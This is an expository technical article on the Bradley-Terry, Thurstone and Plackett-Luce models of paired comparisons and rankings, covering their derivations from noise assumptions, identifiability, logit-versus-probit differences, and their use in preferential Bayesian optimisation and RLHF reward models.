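# Bradley-Terry, Thurstone and Plackett-Luce models in preference-based optimisation and language-model alignment

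## How comparisons become scores

The Bradley-Terry, Thurstone and Plackett-Luce models are statistical models of choice. They convert a record of which options people preferred into a numerical score for each option, and the scores give the probability of any particular choice. The theory goes back to the 1920s, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone studied how people make comparative judgements and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out how to rate chess players from their results. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists many later uses of the Bradley-Terry model, including in studies of journal citations, wine tasting and animal behaviour.

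Two fields of machine learning now rely on these models, and both start from the same few equations. Preferential Bayesian optimisation searches for the best of many options, such as the best settings for graphics software, by asking someone to compare a few of them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its responses.

### Why ask for comparisons

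People's numerical ratings are often unreliable. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) gives several reasons: two people who like an item equally may rate it 7 and 5, the same person's scale drifts over a long session, and the first few items tend to anchor the scale for later ones. Comparisons avoid most of these problems because the judge doesn't have to keep a scale in mind.

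One argument for ratings as the safer choice is that anyone can convert them into comparisons by sorting them. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this argument with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each task went to 100 people, and each person was randomly given either a version that asked for numbers (such as the age of a person in a photograph) or a version that asked which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets.

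| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
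| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and less error-prone in every row. The taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "error" there means how often people disagreed with one another. The results suggest that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. If they did, the two columns of errors would be about equal.

Comparisons also have drawbacks. One answer carries a single bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can carry several, and Shah and colleagues prove that comparisons give better estimates only when their noise is low enough to make up for this. They advise trying both methods first on a few questions with known answers. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from 6 for four options to 45 for ten. Winning a comparison doesn't make an option good either, since, as *To Rate or Not To Rate*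 (2021) points out, a poor option can beat a very poor one by a wide margin. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) takes the middle position that ratings can be more efficient for finding the leading candidates and comparisons better for ranking them.

### Utility, noise and link

To get from answers to scores, one needs an assumption about how people answer. Suppose that each option i has a fixed score r_i, its utility. (When the option is a language model's response, the usual word is reward.) A person who looks at the option does not perceive r_i exactly, but r_i + ε_i, where ε_i is random noise, and picks whichever option has the higher noisy score. This is a random utility model. The person prefers i to j whenever

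r_i + ε_i > r_j + ε_j, that is, whenever ε_j − ε_i < r_i − r_j.

The probability of this event depends on the utilities only through their difference, d = r_i − r_j. The function that turns d into a probability is called the link here, though statistics texts often use that name for its inverse. If the noise terms are independent and follow the same distribution, the link equals one half at d = 0 and rises towards 1 as d grows.

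Different assumptions about the noise produce different links. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic link,

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)),

while the Thurstone model, in its simplest form, assumes normal noise of equal size on every option and arrives at the probit link Φ(d), the cumulative normal curve. In practice the two usually give very similar fits, as Hamilton and colleagues note. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to whole rankings.

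The Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic link, so if i beats j with probability P, the odds P/(1 − P) equal exp(r_i − r_j). Each extra unit of utility for i therefore multiplies its odds of winning by e, about 2.7.

Given a link function, any choice of utilities determines a probability for each answer in the data. If the answers are independent given the utilities, the probability of the whole data set is the product of these probabilities. The likelihood is this product as a function of the unknown utilities. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the utilities that maximise it.

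### A fit by hand

A judge compares option A with option B four times and prefers A three times. The judge then compares B with option C four times and prefers B three times. Nobody compares A with C.

If p is the probability that A beats B, the A–B answers, three for A and one for B, contribute p³(1 − p) to the likelihood. This is 0.063 at p = 0.5, 0.105 at p = 0.75 and 0.073 at p = 0.9. Setting the derivative 3p² − 4p³ to zero shows that the peak is at p = 3/4. The odds there are 3 to 1, so the fitted gap r_A − r_B is ln 3, or about 1.10. The same calculation for B and C gives r_B − r_C = ln 3.

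The model can now predict the result for A and C, the pair that nobody compared. The gap between their scores is ln 3 + ln 3 = ln 9, so the odds are 9 to 1 and the predicted probability that A beats C is 90%. The model assumes that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, which is a substantive assumption about people. Hamilton and colleagues trace its use as a foundation for the model to a 1955 paper by I. J. Good.

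The assumption can also fail. If the judge then compares A with C four times and prefers A only twice, no set of utilities reproduces all three results. Maximum likelihood puts A about 0.34 above B and B about 0.34 above C. The fitted model therefore prefers A to B 58% of the time, compared with 75% in the data, and A to C 67% of the time, compared with 50% in the data. A mismatch of this size may be due to chance with so few answers, but with thousands it would be evidence against the model.

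With only four answers per pair, the estimated gap of 1.10 is also very uncertain. If A and B were equally good, the likelihood of the observed answers would still be 59% of the maximum. Maximum likelihood gives only the best estimate, without a measure of its uncertainty.

### What the answers leave open

Some properties of the utilities stay undetermined however many comparisons are collected, starting with the zero point. In the example, utilities of 2.20, 1.10 and 0 for A, B and C fit exactly as well as 102.20, 101.10 and 100, because only differences enter the link. Software therefore has to set the zero point by convention. Shah and colleagues require the utilities to sum to zero. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's comparisons of short video clips, and rescaled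 the learned rewards to have mean zero. Because the zero point is arbitrary, an option that scores higher than the others need not be a good one, and no number of comparisons can show whether all the options are bad.

If the items fall into separate groups and nobody has compared items from different groups, each group's scores have their own arbitrary additive constant, and the data cannot determine how the groups rank against each other. RLHF data normally have this form because people compare responses to the same prompt. Adding one constant to every reward for the first prompt and a different constant to every reward for the second does not change any of the predicted preferences.

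The unit of utility is just as arbitrary. If s is the size of the noise, then P(i beats j) = σ((r_i − r_j)/s), and doubling both s and every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The data determine only the ratio of the utility gap to the noise, so setting the unit requires assuming a value for the noise. Koyejo's *Human Preference Models* describes the common practice of standardising the noise variance, and the Bradley-Terry formula sets s = 1. Elo chess ratings follow the same curve in a different unit, with 400 points corresponding to odds of 10 to 1, so a Bradley-Terry gap of ln 3 is about 191 Elo points.

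Holding s at 1 matters when judges differ in care. A 60–40 split may come from attentive people comparing two nearly equal options or from careless people comparing two quite different ones, and both cases yield the same small gap in scores.

Another problem is that the maximum-likelihood estimate is not finite when an option never loses. Suppose A beats B in all four comparisons. The likelihood is then σ(d)⁴, which is 0.60 at a gap of 2, 0.97 at 5 and 0.9998 at 10. It keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap maximises it. The same happens if a group of options never loses to the rest, even when its members beat one another. Hamilton and colleagues give a condition that rules this out, from a 1957 paper by L. R. Ford: however the options are divided into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other.

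Small data sets often violate this condition. A common remedy is to state in advance which gaps are plausible, using a probability distribution called the prior. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplying the likelihood by its density gives a product that peaks at a gap of 1.04. At that gap, A has a 74% chance of winning, instead of being treated as certain to win on the basis of four answers. The product, rescaled to form a probability distribution, is called the posterior, and its width shows how much uncertainty remains.

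### Two uses of the same likelihood

Bayesian optimisation looks for the maximum of a function that is difficult or slow to evaluate, using a posterior over the entire function. The prior is usually a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Values at neighbouring points are strongly correlated, so an answer about one option also gives information about similar options that nobody has seen. An acquisition function scores each possible next query, giving high scores where the predicted utility is high, the prediction is very uncertain, or both. The algorithm selects the query with the top score, updates the posterior with the answer and repeats. In the preferential version, every query is a comparison, and one of the links above supplies the likelihood. Brochu and colleagues used this method to help people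 choose the look of a simulated material. The program showed two rendered images, the user picked the one closer to a target, and the program chose the next two. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives the example of searching for the best avocado toast, where every comparison requires eating more toast. After even one comparison, the posterior is no longer a Gaussian process and has to be approximated.

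RLHF applies the likelihood on a much larger scale. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each prompt and response a single score. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model, called the policy in this step, so that its responses earned higher scores. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents the Bradley-Terry likelihood as the standard basis for the reward model. A neural network replaces the Gaussian process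 because the computation a Gaussian process needs scales poorly with the number of dimensions and observations. Since the reward model only approximates what people want, optimising the policy too strongly for its scores can produce responses that score well but that people don't like. Developers therefore commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the language model as it was before this step.

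Preference-based optimisation and language-model alignment have different requirements for the scores. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) aims to find the optimum with as few comparisons as possible. The sizes of the gaps between scores can affect which comparison the algorithm chooses next, but its final answer is a single option. Distorting the utilities doesn't change that answer as long as the best option still has the highest utility.

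A policy trained with a KL penalty has no such protection. The policy that exactly maximises expected reward minus the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the reference model) × exp(reward/β).

An added constant cancels out of this formula, so the arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the trained policy, but the gaps between scores do. Suppose A, B and C from the example are three responses that are equally likely under the reference model, and β = 1. With gaps of ln 3, the trained policy produces them in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1, or 69%, 23% and 8% of the time. Doubling both gaps keeps their order but changes the ratio to 81 : 9 : 1, or 89%, 10% and 1%. An optimiser would return A in both cases, but the language model would produce C a seventh as often in the second.

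## Three models from three assumptions, 1927 to 1980

### Thurstone's normal noise

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone used random noise to explain why people who repeatedly compare the same two weights do not always give the same answer. He called the noisy impression of an object, r_i + ε_i, a discriminal process, and the standard deviation of its noise, σ_i, the object's discriminal dispersion.

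Thurstone took the noise to be normal. The difference between two jointly normal impressions is normal too, with mean r_i − r_j and variance σ_i² + σ_j² − 2ρσ_iσ_j, where ρ is the correlation between the two noise terms. The judge prefers i when the difference is positive, so

P(i beats j) = Φ((r_i − r_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j² − 2ρσ_iσ_j)).

The correlation ρ can be positive because a judge in a generous mood overrates two handwriting samples, or negative because a fine sample makes the one next to it look worse.

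This general formula has too many unknowns to fit, because with a separate correlation for every pair each observed proportion brings a new unknown with it. Thurstone therefore set out five cases. In Case I a single judge answers many times and all pairs share one correlation. That leaves 2n − 1 unknowns for n objects, against n(n − 1)/2 observed proportions, so the method needs at least five objects. Case II applies the same equation to a group of judges who each answer once. Case III sets ρ to zero, and Case IV adds the assumption that the dispersions are nearly equal, which makes the equation approximately linear. Case V, which later researchers used most, makes all the dispersions equal:

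P(i beats j) = Φ((r_i − r_j)/(√2 σ)).

The √2 appears because the difference between two independent noise terms of variance σ² has variance 2σ². Setting σ to 1/√2 gives the plain probit link Φ(d). In the earlier fit by hand, A beat B three times out of four, so the Case V gap is 0.674, since Φ(0.674) = 0.75. If B leads C by the same gap, A's predicted chance of beating C is 91% under Case V and 90% under Bradley-Terry.

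Thurstone considered Case V suitable only for coarse scaling and wanted researchers to test the assumption of equal dispersions before relying on it. An example in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another of his papers, illustrates the danger. Objects A, B and C have dispersions of 1, 1.5 and 2.25. B lies 1 unit above A, and C lies 1.5 units above B. People then prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time as well, because the noise grows in step with the gap. Case V would space the three objects equally. (Some recent work on language models has returned to unequal variances.)

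Thurstone assumed normal noise partly by definition, since he defined the psychological scale as the spacing of objects that makes the noise normal. He thought this definition could still fail a test, because a spacing that makes the noise normal for one object should also do so for its neighbours. He suggested that others try different distributions, such as a triangular one.

### Strengths and odds

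Zermelo's chess model of 1928 needs no theory of perception. Each player has a positive strength v_i, and

P(i beats j) = v_i/(v_i + v_j).

The odds that i beats j are v_i/v_j, so the probability is v_i/(v_i + v_j). Dividing the numerator and denominator by v_i and writing r_i = ln v_i gives the logistic link, 1/(1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))). The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952. Hamilton and colleagues recount that the study of paired comparisons had made little progress in the previous 25 years.

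Many other formulas would also let the stronger player win more often. Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen arguments for this one, and an argument they trace to a 1963 paper by Bühlmann and Huber starts from something like a league table. Suppose that, once the fixtures are known, the players' win totals hold all the information about their strengths. Now take three games in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and compare them with three games in which every result goes the other way. Each player has one win in both sets, so the two sets must be equally probable:

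P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) × P(C beats A) = P(B beats A) × P(C beats B) × P(A beats C).

Rearranging this gives the rule already used in the fit by hand, that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. It follows that if each player's strength is defined as their odds against the same reference player, chosen arbitrarily, the odds between any two players are the ratio of their strengths.

Win totals also determine the fit. At the maximum-likelihood estimate, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. In the earlier example with inconsistent answers, the fitted probabilities give A an expected 2.34 + 2.66 = 5 wins. This matches A's actual total of 5, although the separate results were 3 and 2.

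### Luce's choice axiom

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce dealt with choices from sets of any size in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. Let P_T(i) be the probability that a person chooses i from a full set T. Luce's choice axiom requires that, for every smaller set S that contains i,

P_S(i) = P_T(i) / (the sum of P_T(k) over all k in S).

Under the axiom, removing some options raises the probabilities of the rest in proportion to their original values. If a person chooses A, B and C with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, removing B raises the probability of A to 4/5 and that of C to 1/5.

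The axiom leads directly to strengths. If v_i stands for P_T(i), it becomes

P_S(i) = v_i / (the sum of v_k over all k in S),

so every choice probability is proportional to strength. Multiplying all the strengths by the same constant changes nothing, which is the arbitrary zero point of the utilities in another form. When S has two members, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

The odds of A over C in the example are 4 to 1 whether or not B is available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Luce defended it by imagining a person who first narrows the options to a smaller set and then picks from that set. He argued that for a simple decision, it should not matter which smaller set the person passes through. According to Hamilton and colleagues, he accepted that it probably would matter in complex decisions.

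### From choices to rankings

Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, modelled complete rankings and applied his models to election data, among other things. The simplest of them builds a ranking from the top by choosing the best option from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on, with Luce's probabilities at each step. If the options are numbered in order of rank, then

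P(1, 2, …, n) = v_1/(v_1 + … + v_n) × v_2/(v_2 + … + v_n) × … × v_{n−1}/(v_{n−1} + v_n).

In the Plackett-Luce model, if A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 0.381.

Dansie's 1988 thesis, also titled *The Analysis of Permutations*, describes the further levels of Plackett's full system in detail. For four options, the Plackett-Luce model has 3 free parameters, the next level has 11, and the last has 23, enough to fit any set of probabilities for the 24 possible rankings. At the level with 11 parameters, the choice of the next option can depend on the option placed just before it. The probability of the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes p_12 × p_23/(p_23 + p_24), where p_ij is the probability that i and j take the top two places in that order. The Plackett-Luce model leaves out this dependence, so an option's strength relative to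 the others is the same at every step.

Every pair of options in a Plackett-Luce ranking follows the Bradley-Terry model. The ranking is built from the top, and at the step that first picks either A or B, their chances of being picked are in the ratio v_A to v_B, whatever other options remain. A therefore comes before B with probability v_A/(v_A + v_B). In the example, A is ahead of B in the rankings ABC, ACB and CAB, whose probabilities of 8/21, 4/21 and 2/21 add up to 2/3, matching the formula. However, pairs from a single ranking are not independent, which matters when developers split rankings into pairs for training. A beats B and B beats C in 38% of rankings, but both would happen 44% of the time in two separate comparisons.

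### Gumbel noise

Luce's axiom and Plackett's formula involve no noise, but a random utility model can reproduce both. The noise has to follow the Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential, for which

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)).

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits the result for choices to Holman and Marley. The proof is easiest to follow with timers. Give each option a timer that goes off at a random time T_i, where P(T_i > t) = exp(−v_i t) and v_i = exp(r_i). These times have an exponential distribution with rate v_i. Now consider −ln T_i:

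P(−ln T_i ≤ x) = P(T_i ≥ exp(−x)) = exp(−v_i exp(−x)) = exp(−exp(−(x − r_i))).

This is the distribution of r_i plus Gumbel noise. The option with the highest noisy score is therefore the one whose timer goes off first. Timer i goes off first at time t if it goes off then and all the others are still running, so the probability that it wins the race is

∫₀^∞ v_i exp(−v_i t) × exp(−(the sum of the other strengths) × t) dt = v_i / (the sum of all the strengths).

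This is Luce's formula, and with two options it equals σ(r_i − r_j). Independent Gumbel noise thus gives the logistic link.

The ranking formula follows from a special property of exponential times. If a timer hasn't gone off yet, its remaining time has the same distribution as it had at the start. After the first timer goes off, the rest therefore start again with the same rates, and the next to go off is j with probability v_j divided by the sum of the remaining strengths. Multiplying these probabilities gives the Plackett-Luce model. Dansie proves the product formula from exponential variables of this kind and extends the construction to Plackett's higher levels.

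Hamilton and colleagues attribute a psychological argument for Gumbel noise to a 1967 paper by Thompson and Singh, who treated a sensation as the result of a large number of small stimuli. If the sensation is the average of these stimuli, its distribution is approximately normal, and the Thurstone model follows. If it is the strongest of them, its distribution is approximately Gumbel for many kinds of stimuli, and the Bradley-Terry model follows.

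### Can an experiment identify the noise?

Case V and Luce's model are therefore the same model with different noise. Yellott asked what kind of experiment could determine the shape of the noise. He considered models whose noise terms are independent and identically distributed. He counted two such models as equivalent for an experiment if both can produce exactly the same sets of choice probabilities by varying the utilities.

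Pairwise comparisons usually cannot identify the noise distribution, because they depend only on the difference between two noise terms, and different noise distributions can produce the same distribution of differences. For example, flipping Gumbel noise from left to right does not change the distribution of the differences. Yellott also cites a distribution, constructed by R. G. Laha in 1964, that has the same logistic differences but a formula at least a page long. A perfect fit of the Bradley-Terry model to pairwise data would therefore not show that the noise was Gumbel. Normal noise is an exception. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the sum of two independent variables is normal, both must be normal, so no other noise in Yellott's class can match all the pairwise predictions of Case V.

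Choices among three options can distinguish models that agree on every pair. Yellott proved that Gumbel noise is the only noise in the class he studied that satisfies Luce's axiom for both pairs and triples. If A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, A beats B two times in three and C four times in five under both Gumbel noise and flipped Gumbel noise. But when all three are available, the probability of choosing A is 57% with Gumbel noise and 61% with flipped noise.

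Choices among three options can also reveal problems in a model that fits pairwise choices. In 1969 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed that an animal chooses an option when a fluctuating level of excitation passes the option's threshold. If it passes several thresholds, the animal picks among those options at random. Dawkins's model, Luce's and Case V all fitted his pairwise data very well. For three options, though, the threshold model implies that the chance of choosing the worst one does not depend on how attractive the middle one is. No model in Yellott's class has this implication, and Yellott thought it much too strong to be generally true.

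Yellott conjectured in 1977 that choices among three options can always distinguish two noise distributions, but disproved this in a later note with a counterexample. For any number of options, there are noise distributions that give the same choice probabilities up to that number and give different ones only when one more option is added. These distributions are unusual, and three options are enough for the normal, the Gumbel and other familiar distributions.

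These results require the noise terms to be independent. Adding the same random amount to every option's noise does not change any choice, because choices depend only on the differences between options. So if correlated noise is allowed, many different distributions make exactly the same predictions. For the same reason, we cannot use choices to distinguish Case V with one common correlation between all the noise terms from Case V with none.

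Rankings might seem to offer a way forward, since four options can be ranked in 24 ways but allow only four different choices. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized thurstone models for ranking*, proved that they do not help. If two models of fixed utilities plus noise are equivalent for choices from a set of options and all its subsets, they are equivalent for rankings too. With three options the reason is easy to see. B can beat C without being the overall favourite only if the ranking is A, B, C, so

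P(A, B, C) = P(B beats C) − P(B chosen from all three) = 2/3 − 2/7 = 8/21.

With four or more options, this kind of subtraction no longer determines every ranking, and Yellott gives an example of two random utility models, of a more general kind, that match on all choices but not on rankings. His theorem concerns only the shape of the noise, and a ranking still provides more information about the utilities than a single choice does.

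### Ranking from the bottom

A judge can also build a ranking from the bottom, by picking the worst option first and then the worst of those left. In the natural counterpart of Plackett's model, the judge picks each option as the worst with probability proportional to 1/v_i, so a comparison of just two options still follows the Bradley-Terry model. With three or more options, the two procedures generally give different probabilities for the same ranking.

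If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the probability of the ranking A, C, B depends on whether the judge ranks from the top or the bottom. From the top, the judge picks A as the best with probability 4/7 and then C over B with probability 1/3, which gives 4/21, or 0.190. From the bottom, the weights for A, B and C are 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The judge picks B as the worst with probability 2/7 and then C as worse than A with probability 4/5, which gives 8/35, or 0.229.

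| Ranking, best to worst | Built from the top | Built from the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 0.190 | 0.229 |
| B, A, C | 0.229 | 0.190 |
| B, C, A | 0.057 | 0.095 |
| C, A, B | 0.095 | 0.057 |
| C, B, A | 0.048 | 0.048 |

All the pairwise probabilities are the same in both columns. For instance, the probabilities of the rankings with A ahead of B add up to 2/3 in each. But the two procedures agree on every ranking only if all the options are equally strong. Luce found this conflict in 1959, and Block and Marschak extended his result in 1960.

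Yellott traces the conflict to the shape of the noise. The Gumbel distribution is asymmetric, with a longer upper tail than lower tail, and the right-hand column shows what flipped Gumbel noise would produce. Normal noise is symmetric, so under Case V a ranking has the same probability whether it is made from best to worst or from worst to best. In a computer search, Yellott found that the difference between the two directions never exceeds 0.05 for three options, which he thought practically impossible to detect in an experiment. In the example, someone who looked only at the ranking A, C, B would need about 1,800 rankings in each direction for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

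### Near-duplicates

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is more questionable when some options resemble each other, but it causes no trouble if every option is duplicated equally. Yellott imagines a person choosing one drink, either from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, or from k identical servings of each. The probability of choosing coffee should presumably be the same in both cases. Yellott proved that among models with independent noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for every k. The highest of k Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw shifted up by ln k, and since all three drinks get the same shift, the probabilities do not change. If the noise is confined to a finite range, the highest draw for every drink approaches the top of that range as k grows, so the probability of choosing the drink with the highest utility approaches 1.

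Luce's formula gives implausible probabilities when only one option has a duplicate. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, with an example about records. A listener prefers a Debussy quartet to either of two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony 60% of the time, and has no preference between the two Beethoven recordings. The strengths are then 3 for the Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven recording. When both Beethoven recordings are available, the formula lowers the probability of choosing Debussy from 60% to 43%, although the second recording adds very little to the choice.

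The usual example in economics is a commuter who is equally likely to travel by car or by red bus. A blue bus is then added that is identical except for its colour. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between the car and the red bus must stay even, and the odds between the two buses must also be even, so each option gets a probability of 1/3. One would expect the commuter instead to keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses.

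Replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise does not solve the problem by itself. With three equal utilities and independent noise of any one shape, symmetry alone gives each option 1/3. The error comes from treating the blue bus as a fresh draw, when whatever makes the commuter like the red bus on a particular morning will also make the blue one attractive. Thurstone's general formula allows for this through the correlation. Let all three noise terms be normal with equal variance, with correlation ρ between the buses and none between either bus and the car. Then

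P(car) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2)/(2π).

| Correlation between the buses | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 38.5% | 30.8% |
| 0.9 | 44.9% | 27.5% |
| 0.99 | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 25.0% |

As ρ approaches 1, the probabilities approach the values one would expect.

Correlation matters even when people see only two options at a time. Suppose the blue bus becomes cheaper, which raises its utility by 0.2. The noise on every option has a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.98 between the buses and none between either bus and the car. The noise nearly cancels when the commuter compares the two buses, so they choose the blue bus over the red one 84% of the time, but over the car only 56% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce this pattern, because the car and the red bus are evenly matched and the model therefore has to give the blue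 bus the same odds against both.

Correlated normal noise makes the model harder to compute when there are more than two options. Comparing two options requires only one value of Φ, whatever the correlation. A choice from n options, or a ranking of them, generally requires an integral over n − 1 noise differences, which has no simple formula. With ten options, each observation involves a nine-dimensional integral that must be approximated again whenever the fitting procedure changes the parameters. The Plackett-Luce probability of a full ranking of ten options is a product of nine fractions. Correlated noise also adds parameters to estimate. Once the unit is fixed, ten options have 44 free variances and covariances of the noise differences, in addition to 9 free utilities. Dansie found the model very attractive in concept but wrote in 1988 that new numerical techniques had only gone some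 way towards making it practical. He also described a compromise by the economist Daniel McFadden, a family of generalised extreme value distributions that permits limited departures from independence.

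## How the logistic and probit links differ

For pairwise comparisons, the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models differ only in their link, which is Φ(d) for Thurstone and σ(d) for Bradley-Terry. The two links differ mainly in their values when one option is much better than the other, and in which calculations they make easy.

### Nearly identical fits

*Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models* (Giles, 2016) describes two attempts to find out which link fits a data set better. In 1967 Chambers and Cox took the logistic link as the null hypothesis and looked for the test with the most power to detect the probit link, then swapped the two. In their simulations, the tests needed relatively large samples to have much power. In 2010 Chen and Tsurumi tried five criteria for picking the better model. None worked well when the data were split about evenly between the two outcomes. When the split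 was uneven, two worked, but only with at least 1,000 observations.

*A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) builds a family of models that contains both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. Two players score points at random times, and the first to reach k points wins. With k = 1, this is the race between timers from the derivation of Luce's formula, so it gives the Bradley-Terry model. The time needed to score k points is a sum of k independent waits, which is approximately normal when k is large, so the family approaches the Thurstone model as k grows. Hamilton and colleagues state that the fitted models are usually very similar, citing Chambers and Cox and Stern's later paper *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992).

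A survey of 303 students in Vienna, a running example in Cattelan's *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), shows how similar the results from the two links are. For each of the 15 pairs of six foreign universities, the students said which one they would rather visit. Cattelan counted each "no preference" as half a win for each university and fitted the Thurstone model, with Stockholm's utility set to zero. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the same counts gives the right-hand column.

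| University | Utility, probit link | Utility, logistic link |
|---|---|---|
| London | 0.982 | 1.60 |
| Paris | 0.561 | 0.91 |
| Barcelona | 0.333 | 0.54 |
| St. Gallen | 0.325 | 0.53 |
| Milan | 0.240 | 0.39 |
| Stockholm | 0 | 0 |

Each logistic utility is about 1.62 times the corresponding probit utility. The two models' predicted probabilities differ most for London against Stockholm, at 83.2% and 83.7%. The models are closer to each other than to the data, and both overestimate St. Gallen's share against Stockholm by more than 3 percentage points.

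### Lining up the curves

The factor of 1.62 is a change of unit. The probit link has a slope of 0.399 at d = 0 and the logistic link a slope of 0.25, so the logistic link needs gaps about 1.6 times as large to give the same probabilities for close pairs. The best factor for the whole curve is slightly larger. Feiveson (2010), in *probit vs. logit*, a post to the Stata users' mailing list, gives a least-squares value of 1.701. With this factor, the largest remaining difference is at a probit gap of about 2.04, where Φ(2.04) = 0.979 and σ(1.701 × 2.04) = 0.970. Separating these two probabilities by two standard errors would take roughly 900 to 1,300 comparisons of a pair with exactly that gap, depending on which model is true.

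The models also differ slightly on the earlier chain, in which A beats B and B beats C, each 75% of the time. A's chance of beating C is 0.900 under the logistic link, 0.911 under the probit link and 0.905 under Stern's model with k = 2. If the two 75% probabilities are known exactly, it takes about 2,800 comparisons of A with C for the difference between 0.900 and 0.911 to reach two standard errors. If they also have to be estimated, it takes about 5,500 comparisons of each of the three pairs.

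Longer chains make the difference clearer. In this table, each option beats the next one 75% of the time, and the last two columns give the chance that the bottom option beats the top one.

| Steps in the chain | Logistic link | Probit link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.35% |
| 5 | 0.41% | 0.04% |

After five steps, an upset is about 11 times as likely under the logistic link as under the probit link. But upsets are so rare under both that detecting even this difference takes many comparisons, and researchers seldom collect many comparisons of such one-sided pairs.

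Maximum likelihood estimation handles the change of unit automatically because it can rescale the utilities freely, but a prior's scale is fixed in advance. In the earlier example where A won all four comparisons with B, the logistic link and a normal prior with standard deviation 1 on the gap gave A a 74% chance of winning the next one. The probit link with the same prior gives 86%, because its noise is smaller and the same gap therefore implies a higher chance of winning. Dividing the prior's standard deviation by 1.701 brings the answer back to 73%. Anyone who changes the link in a Bayesian model therefore has to rescale the prior too, or the comparison will mix the effect of the link with the effect of a different prior.

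### The effect of one wrong answer

Suppose that A is better than B by a gap g, but the data contain an answer in favour of B, perhaps because someone clicked the wrong button. The loss for an answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Maximum likelihood minimises the total loss. For the wrong answer, the loss is

ln(1 + exp(g)) under the logistic link, and −ln Φ(−g) under the probit link.

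For large g, the logistic loss is close to g, while the probit loss grows roughly as g²/2. The gradient of the loss measures how hard the answer pulls the two scores together. Under the logistic link, the gradient is σ(g), which never exceeds 1. Under the probit link, it is φ(g)/Φ(−g), where φ is the normal density. This is approximately g + 1/g for large g, so it has no upper limit.

The two links differ partly because they measure the gap in different units. The table therefore shows the logistic link twice, once at the same numerical gap as the probit link and once at a matched scale, where the logistic gap is 1.701g. Gradients for the matched version are given per unit of the probit scale.

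| Gap g | Probit loss | Probit gradient | Logistic loss, raw | Logistic gradient, raw | Logistic loss, matched | Logistic gradient, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 1.87 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 3.78 | 2.37 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 3.43 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 10.36 | 4.23 | 4.02 | 0.98 | 6.81 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 20.74 | 6.16 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 10.21 | 1.70 |

At the matched scale, when the lower-scored item wins a comparison, the loss gradient is almost the same size under both links if the score gap is 1. At a gap of 6, the gradient is more than three times as large under the probit link.

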